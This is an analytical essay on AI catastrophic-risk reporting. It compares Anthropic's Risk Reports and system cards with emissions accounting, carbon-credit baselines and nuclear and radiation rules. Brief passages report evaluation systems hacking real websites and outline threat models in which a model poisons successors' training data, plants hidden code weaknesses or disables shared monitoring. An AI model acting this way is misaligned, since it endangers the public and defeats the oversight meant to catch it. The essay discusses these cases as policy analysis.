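Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, will have to discuss the threshold and whether the company meets the corresponding recommendations. These call for a strong argument that even users backed by leading states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged that neither its security nor any other frontier developer's was designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Unless this has changed, Anthropic will have to admit in the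 report that it falls short of its own recommendation.

An outside review may also become mandatory. Anthropic requires one when a report covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold, and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The next report's public version would probably omit that much if Anthropic withholds the same kind of evidence that it redacted from METR's assessment. It is less certain that the report will cover highly capable models. Anthropic's November statement was based on future models, so the company could argue that none of the models in the next report has crossed the threshold.

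If the requirement applies, at least one reviewer must see each section with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust has to approve the choice of reviewers.

Crossing the threshold triggers the rules on marginal risk only if Anthropic also argues from marginal risk to justify going ahead. The four-part analysis is then required only if industry-wide risk is found to be high, while approval by the Board and the Trust is required whenever the argument plays a major role. The next report will be the first in which Anthropic could plausibly need such an argument, since it does not promise to act alone in meeting its recommendations for automated research.

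### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to publish comparable estimates of both absolute and marginal risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers remaining risk and rivals' deployments internally, but the company's public verdicts mostly classify capability. The research on OpenAI's gpt-oss models probably comes closest, though it estimated neither.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework does not commit the company to publishing its marginal risk or the risk if every developer did the same.

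## Risk per model and risk across everything a company runs

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the company as a whole, while the system card it publishes with each major release covers one new model. Adding up the risks in the system cards would not give the risk from all of the company's own systems, for some of the same reasons that different developers' marginal risks do not add up to the total risk.

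Even counting a company's models is difficult. Anthropic saves several versions of each model during training, including one without safeguards, and told Axios that it trains and tests many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Its February 2026 report also considered Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted for classified government work. Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often than the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 with tasks that would usually count as misuse, so testing only the ordinary model would have been a poor way to predict how Claude Gov handles dangerous requests.

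A company may also be responsible for models it no longer controls. As long as people keep copies of gpt-oss's weights, any catastrophe it contributes to will count towards OpenAI's own-systems risk.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.8 with one of its own earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of capability. Mythos Preview was the company's most capable model on May 28, 2026, the date of the Opus 4.8 system card. Anthropic also concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 remained low with its current safeguards.

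Comparing Opus 4.8 with a different earlier model would have changed the answer. Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had not made it generally available. The best Claude model that was generally available was Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.8 outperformed it in nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat better on most of the hacking tests without safeguards, though the two performed about equally with safeguards. For an attacker without access to Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 advanced the frontier of what Anthropic offered.

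A weaker model can add more risk than a stronger one if it is used more widely. Suppose a restricted model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe on each task and performs a billion tasks a year. Its yearly risk is 0.1%. The company then releases a weaker model that is half as dangerous per task but performs ten billion tasks a year. This model adds about 0.5 percentage points, five times the risk from the restricted one, even though it doesn't advance the frontier. A new model would add no risk if it only took over the work of an equally dangerous predecessor, which may be roughly what happens when users move from one version of Opus to the next.

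Anthropic considered how general access affects one of the threats it assesses. A widely available model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments, and the system card analyzes each possibility separately.

The comparison also treats the risk from Mythos Preview as given. In April, Anthropic rated that model's overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. By May, that increase was part of the baseline, so someone who read only the system card for Opus 4.8 would have found no increase in misalignment risk.

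Between Risk Reports, Anthropic's current policy requires it to analyse a newly released model only if that model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It therefore might not have to analyse a model like Opus 4.8 until the next report. A company with this rule could analyse one very capable model that has few users, then release several slightly weaker ones to everybody without another analysis for months. Anthropic may publish an analysis voluntarily, and its system cards are meant to explain how a new model changes the latest risk assessment.

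People also disagree about which releases require a risk analysis. A critic's essay, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that giving Mythos to launch partners should already have triggered one under an earlier version of the policy. If only a general release counts, many large organisations could be using a model before its developer has to publish anything about its risks.

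### What a company-wide report covers

Anthropic described its February report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally, but it based its argument mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. For automated research, it reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not replace its researchers and that its other models were weaker. This is a good argument about whether any single model has a capability, but it is less useful for accidents, because weaker models performing many more tasks could together be more dangerous than the most capable one.

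For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic examined both Opus 4.6, which had the company's stricter safeguards, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model with only basic safeguards. An attacker might do better with a weaker model that answers than with a stronger one that refuses.

Suppose one attacker tries each year, with a 0.5% chance of success using an old, lightly protected model and a 0.2% chance using a new, well-protected one. The attacker chooses the old model, so the company's misuse risk is 0.5% a year. Releasing the new model adds no risk, and summing the two figures to get 0.7% would be wrong unless the attacker gained from using both. Retiring the old model would reduce the risk to 0.2%, but a report on the new model alone would give the company no reason to consider this.

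The August report covered two models that Anthropic had not released. "Model 1" was broadly similar to the company's Mythos models, according to Mowshowitz. "Model 2" was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Axios reported that Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding, data generation and autonomous work, and had no plans to release it. If Anthropic had assessed only the models it released, the public would have learned nothing about the risks of Model 2, which may have been the most important model inside the company.

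Anthropic's Risk Reports don't have to cover every internal model. The older rule, as quoted in the critic's essay, applied to internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic must instead include an internal model if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in a previous Risk Report. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

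Since Model 2 was in the August report, a similar internal model might not have to appear in the next one, even if it were more dangerous than anything the public could use. Read literally, the rule might not require the next report to include Model 2 either. The rule also leaves out weapons risks for internal models, although someone who stole one could use it to help make a weapon. Anthropic can include more models than the rule requires, and readers of the next report will need to check whether it has.

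METR has also assessed groups of models together. Its November verdict of low risk applied to Anthropic's "July 15th models", meaning those the company had on that date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human involvement, and a company may run many copies of the same model as agents at once.

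### Four models that might fail together

To combine the risks of several models, a company has to know how often they would fail together. Suppose it runs four models, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is:

1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.40%

If all four models always fail in the same years, the combined risk is 0.10%. If they share only some causes of failure, the combined risk lies in between.

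| Causes of failure | Combined yearly risk | Risk added by the fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 0.40% | 0.10 percentage points |
| Half shared by all four, half separate | 0.25% | 0.05 percentage points |
| Entirely shared | 0.10% | None |

The company could truthfully report a risk of 0.1% for each model in every row. If the models' risks had entirely shared causes, it could also report that the fourth model added no risk. But fixing the shared flaw would then make all four models safe, whereas if the risks were independent, fixing one model's flaw would remove about a quarter of the combined risk.

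The probability of "a catastrophe" also does not measure severity. Four models failing together could cause a much worse catastrophe than one model failing, but either would count as one event.

Anthropic has reasons to expect its models to be alike. One of its arguments in the August report is that experience with earlier models makes severe, widespread (or "pervasive") misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. This is reasonable evidence if the models resemble each other. But the more alike they are, the more likely they are to share a flaw. Tests of four similar models are then much weaker evidence than four independent tests, especially if Anthropic uses the same methods each time and those methods can't detect the flaw.

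Models can also share failures unrelated to their training. The Next Web reported that biology filters were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, from around the release of Claude Opus 4 until after the release of Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz describes another case, in which Anthropic unintentionally gave AI systems open access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation. In three incidents, the systems hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large review it conducted after events at OpenAI. Neither mistake is known to have caused a catastrophe, but both show why it can be misleading to treat every model, or every run of a model, as an independent chance of failure.

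One model can also cause another to fail. Anthropic's list of ways misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe includes a model poisoning its successors' training data and a model leaving hidden weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to exploit. The earlier model might be harmless by itself, and the later one might pass every test that didn't include such weaknesses.

### Several reactors on one site

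Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with power stations that have several reactors. For decades, they usually calculated the yearly probability of core damage at a single reactor and largely ignored the others on the site. If four reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage and fail independently, the site would have an accident about once in 2,500 years on average. If the reactors always fail together, accidents would happen only once in 10,000 years on average, but each would damage all four cores.

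The March 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had six reactors, showed how much reactors on one site can affect each other. An earthquake and tsunami knocked out most of the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared exhaust pipes into reactor 4's building and exploded there, although reactor 4's core held no fuel. Explosions at some reactors also damaged equipment that workers needed to cool others. Calculating the risk of each reactor separately would have left out these connections.

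Sharing equipment also helped. A diesel generator at reactor 6 survived the tsunami, and workers used it to supply reactor 5 as well.

AI models that share a monitoring system have both kinds of connection. If one model disabled the monitoring, the company might stop noticing dangerous behaviour by the rest. If the monitoring exposed a flaw in one model, the company could look for the same flaw in the others and fix it in every model that had it. An analyst who assumed independence would miss both effects, so the 0.40% in the example could be too high or too low for a real company. Each model's 0.1% might also depend on what the others do.

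### Risk per release, per year and per lifetime

Company-wide risk also depends on how long models stay in use. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and runs each one for 18 months, so nine are in service at any time. If each has an independent 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk over one model's lifetime is about 0.15%, and the company's risk from all nine is about 0.9% a year.

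If the company releases models twice as often and still keeps each for 18 months, it will have 18 in service. The lifetime risk of each model stays at 0.15%, but the company's yearly risk doubles to about 1.8%. Checking each release against a risk limit would not reveal the change. But if users spread the same work over twice as many models, each model would do half as much, and the company's yearly risk from accidents might not change.

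Risk can increase without any release. If twice as many people use a model, or the company runs twice as many copies for its own research, the number of opportunities for an accident can double while the model's test results stay the same. Anthropic's rules for updates between Risk Reports depend on how capable or risky a model is, and have no separate trigger for a large increase in use. The next Risk Report could still take the increase into account.

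A model with published weights has no retirement date. If it had a 0.1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, the chance over 20 years would be about 2%, assuming that attackers and defences did not change. The annual chance might fall as people moved to better models, or rise as they learned to combine the old model with new tools.

Verbal risk ratings usually don't include a time period. METR's finding is limited to the July 15th models, but "low" could refer to the risk over a year or over the models' whole time in use. The finding also doesn't cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after that date.

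### What companies have to file

Laws on frontier AI require some documents for each model and others for the whole company. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to produce a company-wide framework and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A summary can cover several internal models, and the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

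The EU Code of Practice also combines a company-wide framework with reports on individual models, which developers submit to the EU's AI Office. A developer can cover several models in one report if it can't explain its assessment of one without referring to another. The Code also lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This per-model comparison has the same weakness as the one Anthropic made for Opus 4.8 if the new model will have many more users.

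Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that SB 53, the EU Code and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to plan for risks from internal use and to report on their safeguards and any remaining risk. They note that companies often use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release, and that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A report published only at release would come too late to warn anyone about that period.

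Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format for internal-use reports that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A company would write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They suggest companies can generally focus on their most capable or highest-risk internal model. This would keep the reports manageable and probably capture most of the danger when one model is far ahead of the rest. Such a report would be less informative for a company with many similar models, where the combined risk depends on how many it runs and whether they would fail together.

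## Emissions inventories and avoided-emissions claims as a precedent

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions keep their inventories separate from their avoided-emissions claims. An inventory counts what a company and its supply chain emit in a year. It resembles own-systems risk because the company doesn't subtract emissions that would have happened anyway. An avoided-emissions claim has the same structure as marginal risk, since it compares emissions with a product or project to emissions in a hypothetical world without it.

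The best-known rules come from the GHG Protocol, a partnership between the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of large companies. WRI and WBCSD published the Protocol's Corporate Standard in 2001 and revised it in 2004, according to the GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting* (2023).

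### What an inventory counts

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* separates direct emissions, which come from sources the company owns or controls, from indirect emissions, which result from the company's activities but come from sources that belong to others. Scope 1 covers direct emissions. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling a company buys. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions in the rest of the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product.

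Companies calculate many of these figures rather than measuring them. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as litres of diesel burned, by an emission factor. For example, burning a thousand litres of diesel at about 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide per litre emits about 2.7 tonnes.

If every owner of an emissions source reported its Scope 1 emissions correctly, their sum would equal the total from those sources. Adding up complete inventories, which also include Scopes 2 and 3, would count some emissions more than once. A tonne from a coal power station is in Scope 1 for the station's owner, Scope 2 for a factory that buys the electricity and Scope 3 for a shop that sells the factory's goods. The GHG Protocol rules out double counting within one company's inventory but allows several companies to count the same tonne.

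A company tracks its progress by comparing each inventory with the one for a base year. According to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025), it must choose a base year with verifiable data, explain the choice and adopt a policy for recalculating that year's emissions. For example, if the company sells a factory that emitted 20,000 tonnes in the base year, it subtracts those tonnes from the base-year figure so that the sale doesn't look like a cut in emissions.

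Unlike a baseline, a base year actually happened. The change in a company's emissions since its base year is therefore a fact, but it doesn't show what the company achieved. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) gives the example of regulators making the electricity grid cleaner, which may lower every customer's Scope 2 emissions even though the customers did nothing. The GHG Management Institute goes further and argues that the corporate standard is unfit for most of its purposes.

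A "2023 baseline" for AI risk is like a base year in emissions accounting if it means the whole world as it was in 2023, but like a true baseline if only AI stays at its 2023 level while everything else changes.

### Additionality

The GHG Protocol has a separate method for projects, such as protecting a forest or capturing gas from a landfill. The reduction is:

emissions in the baseline − emissions with the project

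Marginal risk measures harm added instead of harm prevented, so it reverses the order of the subtraction. In both cases, the company gains by exaggerating how bad things would be without its project or model. Higher estimated emissions without the project make the project look more beneficial, and higher estimated risk without the AI model makes the model look less harmful.

An emissions reduction is "additional" if it would not have happened anyway. This matters most when the project's owner sells the reduction as a carbon credit, which lets the buyer emit more. Suppose a factory buys 1,000 one-tonne credits from a wind farm and emits 1,000 tonnes above its limit. If the wind farm replaced coal power only because of the money from credits, its reduction offsets the factory's extra emissions. If investors would have built it regardless, global emissions are 1,000 tonnes higher than without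 the trade.

Standard-setters still disagree about what additionality means, and the GHG Protocol's 2026 white paper lists eight definitions. Some require that the effect would not have occurred without the project, and others that it would not have occurred without the revenue from credits. A charity that gives away efficient cooking stoves may meet the first requirement but not the second, if it would have given them away without selling any credits.

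The Corporate Standard also requires project accounts to address side effects. Protecting one forest may send loggers to another, and a fire may later release the carbon that a project stored. A trial of an AI model's uplift can miss similar effects, such as attackers switching to a rival developer's model.

### How a company chooses its own baseline

The second edition of WBCSD's voluntary *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to ordinary products. A company may claim avoided emissions only if it passes three "gates": it has a credible climate strategy, the product has recognised potential to cut emissions, and the cut is significant and demonstrably due to the product. Products for extracting or selling fossil fuels don't qualify.

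The company then chooses the baseline, which WBCSD calls the reference scenario. It should be the most likely alternative, and when in doubt the company should make the choice that produces the smaller claim. WBCSD acknowledges that the scenario is hypothetical and "cannot be proven". It recommends an outside review of the assessment but does not require one.

In an invented example, a heat pump emits 25 kg over ten years and a gas boiler emits 33 kg, counting manufacture and disposal. A seller who assumed that every customer would otherwise have bought a boiler would claim 8 kg per heat pump. WBCSD instead uses the average emissions of the heating systems sold that year. If 90% were boilers and 10% were heat pumps, the average would be 32.2 kg and the claim would fall to 7.2 kg. The claim would be 4 kg if half the systems sold were heat pumps, and zero if all of them were.

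Marginal risk fell to zero in the same way in the example of five equivalent AI models. A zero is harmless for heat pumps, because it means that the cleaner product has become standard, but for AI models it may mean that equally dangerous models are already widespread.

WBCSD's worked example, meant to teach companies how to calculate avoided emissions, makes a mistake when it repeats the heat pump calculation for a single year. Its figures imply 3.45 kg for the market mix and 3.0 kg for the heat pump, a difference of 0.45 kg. But it subtracts 2.5 kg instead of 3.0 kg and reports 0.95 kg. An error of one sixth in the heat pump figure more than doubles the difference.

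Companies also tend to look only for emissions reductions. According to GHG Protocol's *Many Companies Inaccurately Estimate the Climate Benefits of Their Products*, WRI reviewed claims by more than 300 companies and found that all of them reported avoided emissions and none explicitly considered how its products might increase emissions. The full paper, WRI's *Estimating and Reporting the Comparative Emissions Impacts of Products* (2019), proposes a neutral framework that covers both positive and negative effects.

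WBCSD's method for avoided-emissions claims does not count the emissions a product adds, such as those from a car sold to someone who would otherwise have kept using public transport. A company must instead disclose what share of its revenue comes from the products behind its claim. Readers can then see how much of the business the claim leaves out, but not whether the rest of the business adds more emissions than the claimed products avoid.

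### A window maker whose emissions rise

A company's emissions inventory can grow because its cleaner product sells well. WBCSD describes a maker of high-performance glazing whose factories emit more than before, while buildings with its windows need less energy.

Suppose a company makes 100,000 ordinary windows in its first year and emits 100 kg making each one. It then switches to a better window that emits 150 kg to make but saves 500 kg of heating emissions over its lifetime. For simplicity, assume that the inventory includes only manufacturing and that customers would otherwise have bought ordinary windows. Each better window then avoids 450 kg, which is the 500 kg saved on heating minus the extra 50 kg from manufacturing.

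| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows sold | 100,000 ordinary | 120,000 better | 200,000 better |
| Inventory | 10,000 tonnes | 18,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |
| Avoided emissions, over the windows' lifetime | 0 | 54,000 tonnes | 90,000 tonnes |

By the third year the inventory has tripled, with the company's factories emitting 30,000 tonnes, but the company may still be reducing emissions overall. The 90,000 tonnes of avoided emissions are ones that other people may not produce over the coming decades, if the company is right about what they would have bought. Subtracting them from the inventory would give −60,000 tonnes, which would wrongly imply that the factories removed carbon dioxide from the air.

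WBCSD therefore forbids "netting", or subtracting avoided emissions from the inventory. Companies must report the two separately and may not use avoided emissions to call themselves carbon neutral. The GHG Protocol's standards also let companies report avoided emissions and project reductions, but only separately from Scopes 1 and 3, as its *Actions and Market Instruments Standard Development Plan* (2025) explains.

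A company can claim avoided emissions even when emissions rise. If a builder puts up a house that emits 3 tonnes a year where the average new house would emit 5, it can claim 2 avoided tonnes a year, even though the house adds 3 tonnes a year to the atmosphere. WBCSD calls this a "lesser increase" and recommends that companies state how much of their claim reflects a real reduction. An AI developer could make the same distinction. If its new model is safer than the one customers would otherwise use, the model's marginal risk would be negative, even if total risk was higher than the year before.

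### Two firms that claim the same reduction

When several companies contribute to one product, the avoided emissions they claim can add up to more than the real saving. Suppose an electric car emits 20 tonnes over its lifetime, and the petrol car its buyer would otherwise have chosen emits 45. The saving is 25 tonnes. The carmaker claims all 25, since the buyer would have driven a petrol car if the electric one weren't available. The battery maker also claims 25, because the car can't run without a battery. Together they claim 50 tonnes. The harm from the attack that needed two AI models can be double-counted in the same way.

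Under WBCSD's optional method for dividing the saving, companies should first try to measure each contribution exactly. If they can't, they may divide the saving in proportion to something relevant, such as cost, and if that isn't possible either, they split it equally. If the battery accounts for 40% of the car's cost, its maker gets 10 tonnes and the carmaker 15. An equal split gives each 12.5 tonnes, the same as the Shapley value. WBCSD concedes that every method except exact measurement involves arbitrary choices and allows cherry-picking. However, an exact contribution may not exist when both parts are necessary.

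The rules are stricter within one company, which can't count the same avoided emissions twice. In another of WBCSD's examples, one division of a company makes batteries and another makes electric cars. The batteries it sells to other carmakers avoid 600,000 tonnes of emissions, and its own cars avoid 1,000,000. The batteries in its own cars would account for another 200,000 tonnes, but the company has to leave these out because the cars' figure already includes them. Its total is 1.6 million tonnes instead of 1.8 million. This calculation doesn't prevent the other carmakers from claiming the same 600,000 tonnes.

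### The revision of the GHG Protocol

The GHG Protocol is rewriting its standards, and its *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026), published in July, would merge the separate corporate standards into a third version of the Corporate Standard. The March white paper had proposed that companies publish up to four statements. The first, the existing inventory of physical emissions, is the only one certain to be mandatory. The second is an inventory that reflects contracts, such as a purchase of certified low-carbon fuel. The third is an "impact statement" for avoided emissions and other differences from a baseline, and the fourth contains indicators in other units, such as money spent on climate projects.

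A group of electricity experts had proposed a method closer to netting. Under their "Marginal Impact Method", a company would have estimated the emissions its electricity use causes and the emissions its purchases of clean power avoid, and combined them into one "net impact". This was more defensible than subtracting avoided emissions from an inventory, because both estimates would have been differences from a baseline. The GHG Protocol's standards board still left the method out of its public consultation, which covered only avoided emissions. The board passed the wider question to the group designing the impact statement.

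That group has not settled who should set the baseline. Its open questions include which baselines companies should use, what safeguards would standardise the choice and whether two organisations may claim the same reduction. These questions remain hard after more than two decades of corporate emissions accounting, which suggests that AI developers are unlikely to settle similar questions quickly.

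The white paper recommends that a company unsure of its baseline emissions choose a low estimate, so that it doesn't overstate its reduction. The equivalent for AI would be a low estimate of the risk without the model. A developer that estimates the risk at 1.2% a year with its model and between 0.9% and 1.1% without it would use 0.9% as the baseline, and report an increase of 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.1.

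### Inflated baselines in carbon credits

Researchers have checked the baselines behind carbon credits against what happened later. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West et al., 2023) examined 26 project sites in six countries. The projects earned credits for keeping deforestation below the level forecast without them.

The researchers replaced these forecasts with synthetic controls. For each project, they combined data from similar places without a project, weighted so that the combination resembled the project area before the work began. They then used later deforestation in the combined areas to estimate what would have happened without the project.

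West and colleagues found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Suppose a developer forecasts that 1,000 hectares of forest will be lost without a project, and only 250 are lost with it. The developer claims to have saved 750 hectares. If the comparison areas imply that only 350 hectares would have been lost without the project, it saved 100, about 13% of the claim.

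An honest forecast can be wrong. Crop prices may fall, or a new government may start enforcing the law, and loggers then leave both the project area and neighbouring areas alone. But independent, honest errors should sometimes understate a project's effect. When most of them overstate it, the more likely explanation is that the rules leave too much room for favourable choices. West and colleagues called for urgent changes to the methods for setting baselines. In *Forest carbon offsets are failing*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Jones and Lewis (2023) agreed that projects had overestimated their reductions.

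According to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, disputed a report in *The Guardian*, based on an earlier version of the study, that many credits were "worthless". Verra also questioned the researchers' method, but accepted that there was room for improvement. Its objection to the method has some merit, because a synthetic control is itself an estimate and depends on finding comparable places. In November 2023, Verra published new rules under which it manages the setting of baselines for forest projects. The rules address the critics' main complaint, though they don't prove the critics' numbers right.

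The problem extends beyond forests. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar work that earned no credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. The paper estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions.

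The share was 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23 (an industrial waste gas), 25% for preventing deforestation and 11% for efficient cooking stoves. For wind power and improved forest management, the researchers found no statistically significant reduction. The high figure for HFC-23 makes sense, since a factory has little reason to destroy a waste gas unless someone pays or compels it to. A wind farm can earn money by selling electricity, so it is much harder to show that it was built because of the credits.

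### What AI developers could borrow

Keeping separate accounts would be the easiest of these rules to adopt. A developer would report its own-systems risk in full, then its marginal risk and the baseline used to calculate it, and would never use the marginal risk to reduce the own-systems figure. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report discussed two quantities for each threat but gave one rating, which is roughly like describing a company's emissions and its avoided emissions with a single word. Under this rule, Anthropic could argue in its marginal-risk account that it makes the world safer than it would be without the company, as Amodei hopes, but that argument would not lower its own-systems figure.

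AI developers could also copy WBCSD's recalculation rules. WBCSD requires companies to revisit their calculations at least every five years and encourages them to publish the original and recalculated figures together. An AI developer that moved its baseline from last year's best rival model to this year's could likewise report the increase in risk over both. If the increase was 0.1 percentage points over the new baseline and 0.6 over the old one, readers would see growth in risk that they would miss if given only the new figure.

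The carbon-credit studies are a strong reason not to let a company choose the baseline it benefits from. A public body could instead specify one dated set of comparison models and tools for each threat, and every developer would test against it. The developers in the earlier example could then not reverse their ranking by choosing different baselines. Independence would still be a matter of degree. Verra, for example, has less at stake in any one forest than the project's developer, but its business depends on people trading credits.

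### Where the comparison fails

The GHG Protocol treats the inventory as the foundation because it describes emissions that took place. A haulage company can multiply its litres of diesel by a known emission factor, but an AI developer has no known catastrophe factor to apply to the number of conversations with its model. The level of risk and the difference in risk are both judgements about events that have not happened, and the difference is sometimes easier to estimate. The case for publishing own-systems risk therefore can't be that it is better measured.

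A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever chimney it comes from, so an accountant can add tonnes from different sources after removing any double counting. Probabilities of harm from different AI developers can't be added this way, because the developers' risks can overlap or reinforce each other. A shared reporting format would therefore make their figures comparable but not additive.

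Avoided-emissions claims differ most from AI risk estimates in whether the baseline can be checked afterwards. West and colleagues compared each project with other forests, and Probst and colleagues averaged over thousands of projects. Trials with volunteers allow a similar check on uplift. The baseline probability of a catastrophe cannot be checked this way, because researchers cannot observe a world in which the developer never released its model. An independent body could stop developers from choosing convenient baselines, but nobody could later show how far the chosen baseline had been from the truth.

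## Nuclear, radiation and air-quality rules that limit both the total and each addition

Emissions accountants report a level and a difference in separate statements, but some safety regulators use both in a single decision. Before they approve a change, they ask how much risk or pollution it would add and what the total would then be.

### Changes to a nuclear power plant

US nuclear plant operators need permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for many plant changes, such as testing certain safety equipment less often. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how operators can support their requests with risk estimates. The guide is not a regulation, and operators may support their requests in other ways. The 2018 revision is the latest in NRC's *Power Reactors (Division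 1)*, a list of such guides updated in February 2026.

The NRC uses two measures of risk. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents a year that damage a reactor's core. Large early release frequency counts only the accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. Operators calculate both with a model of how equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as earthquakes could combine to cause an accident.

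The guide sorts proposed changes into three regions. The figures below are accidents per million years of operating one reactor.

| Region | Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | Condition on the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Less than 1 | Less than 0.1 | Normally none |
| II | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Core damage below 100, large early releases below 10 |
| I | More than 10 | More than 1 | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

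A change has to meet the guidelines for both measures. If it clearly reduces them, the operator doesn't have to calculate the totals.

Suppose two operators want to test their backup pumps less often. At either plant, this would add 4 core damage accidents and 0.3 large early releases per million years, which puts the request in Region II. The first plant has totals of 40 and 3, so its request meets the guidelines. The second has totals of 150 and 6, and its request fails because its core damage total is above 100. If the second operator installed better backup power and reduced that total to 80, the NRC could consider the same request.

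The marginal risk is identical at the two plants, so a regulator who saw only that figure would have to treat them alike.

An increase of less than 1 is under 1% of the guideline total of 100, too little to make much difference to whether a plant is safe. The NRC also notes that an operator has fewer modelling questions to settle when it needs to estimate only the change in risk and that change involves only part of the plant model. An increase of 10 is a tenth of the guideline total. A few increases of that size could use up a plant's remaining margin, so the NRC needs to know how large that margin is.

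The NRC does not automatically accept even a very small increase in core damage frequency. If a partial analysis, a known weakness or the plant's history suggests that the frequency may be considerably above 100 per million years, the NRC wants the operator to focus on reducing it. The operator may then have to explain why it shouldn't focus on that before the NRC will consider the change.

The NRC could have allowed larger increases as long as the public remained adequately protected. It decided against this because of the uncertainties, and because new safety issues keep emerging even though the industry is mature. Both reasons apply more strongly to frontier AI, where developers release new models every few months.

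### Tracking cumulative changes

As with AI releases, an operator could stay under these thresholds by splitting a large change into small ones or by making many unrelated small changes.

The NRC deals with this mainly by asking operators to keep the total up to date. The operator's plant model should already include the effects of earlier changes. The operator should list any other submitted changes that are not yet in the model, with the calculated effect of each on risk. When a result comes close to a threshold, the application should also describe the cumulative effect of past changes and the trend in the total.

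Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 85 and makes changes that add 4 each. The first three bring it to 97, and a fourth would bring it to 101. If the operator kept using the original 85 in its applications, every change would seem to leave plenty of room.

These protections depend on judgement. The NRC calls the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry" and reviews requests more closely as they approach a line. The guide doesn't limit the number of Region III changes, so a long series could take a plant past 100 unless the operator or a reviewer objected to the trend.

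The NRC also lets operators combine several changes in one request and offset increases in risk with reductions, a kind of netting that WBCSD forbids for emissions. The changes should normally be related, and if any of them raises risk, the operator has to calculate the effect of each one separately. The operator also should not offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, with a reduction in risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake.

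The guide's "total" covers one reactor, so it is closer to own-systems risk than to the total risk from a whole industry. A hundred reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 100 per million years, would together have about one core damage accident a century. A limit for each reactor also doesn't settle how to treat several reactors on one site.

The thresholds could change, because in July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor licensing rules, including both sets under which operators use the guide.

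### Radiation from several sources

Radiation regulators add up what different operators contribute. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations underlie most national rules, distinguishes between assessing a single source's effect on everyone it might expose and assessing a single person's exposure from all sources.

EU law uses both. Under the radiation protection directive on EUR-Lex (2014), a member of the public may receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all authorised practices together. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of the harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. Where appropriate, the authorities also set a dose constraint, which is a cap on what one person may receive from the planned operation of one source. They have to make the constraints consistent with the limit on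 the sum:

dose from source 1 + dose from source 2 + … ≤ 1 millisievert a year

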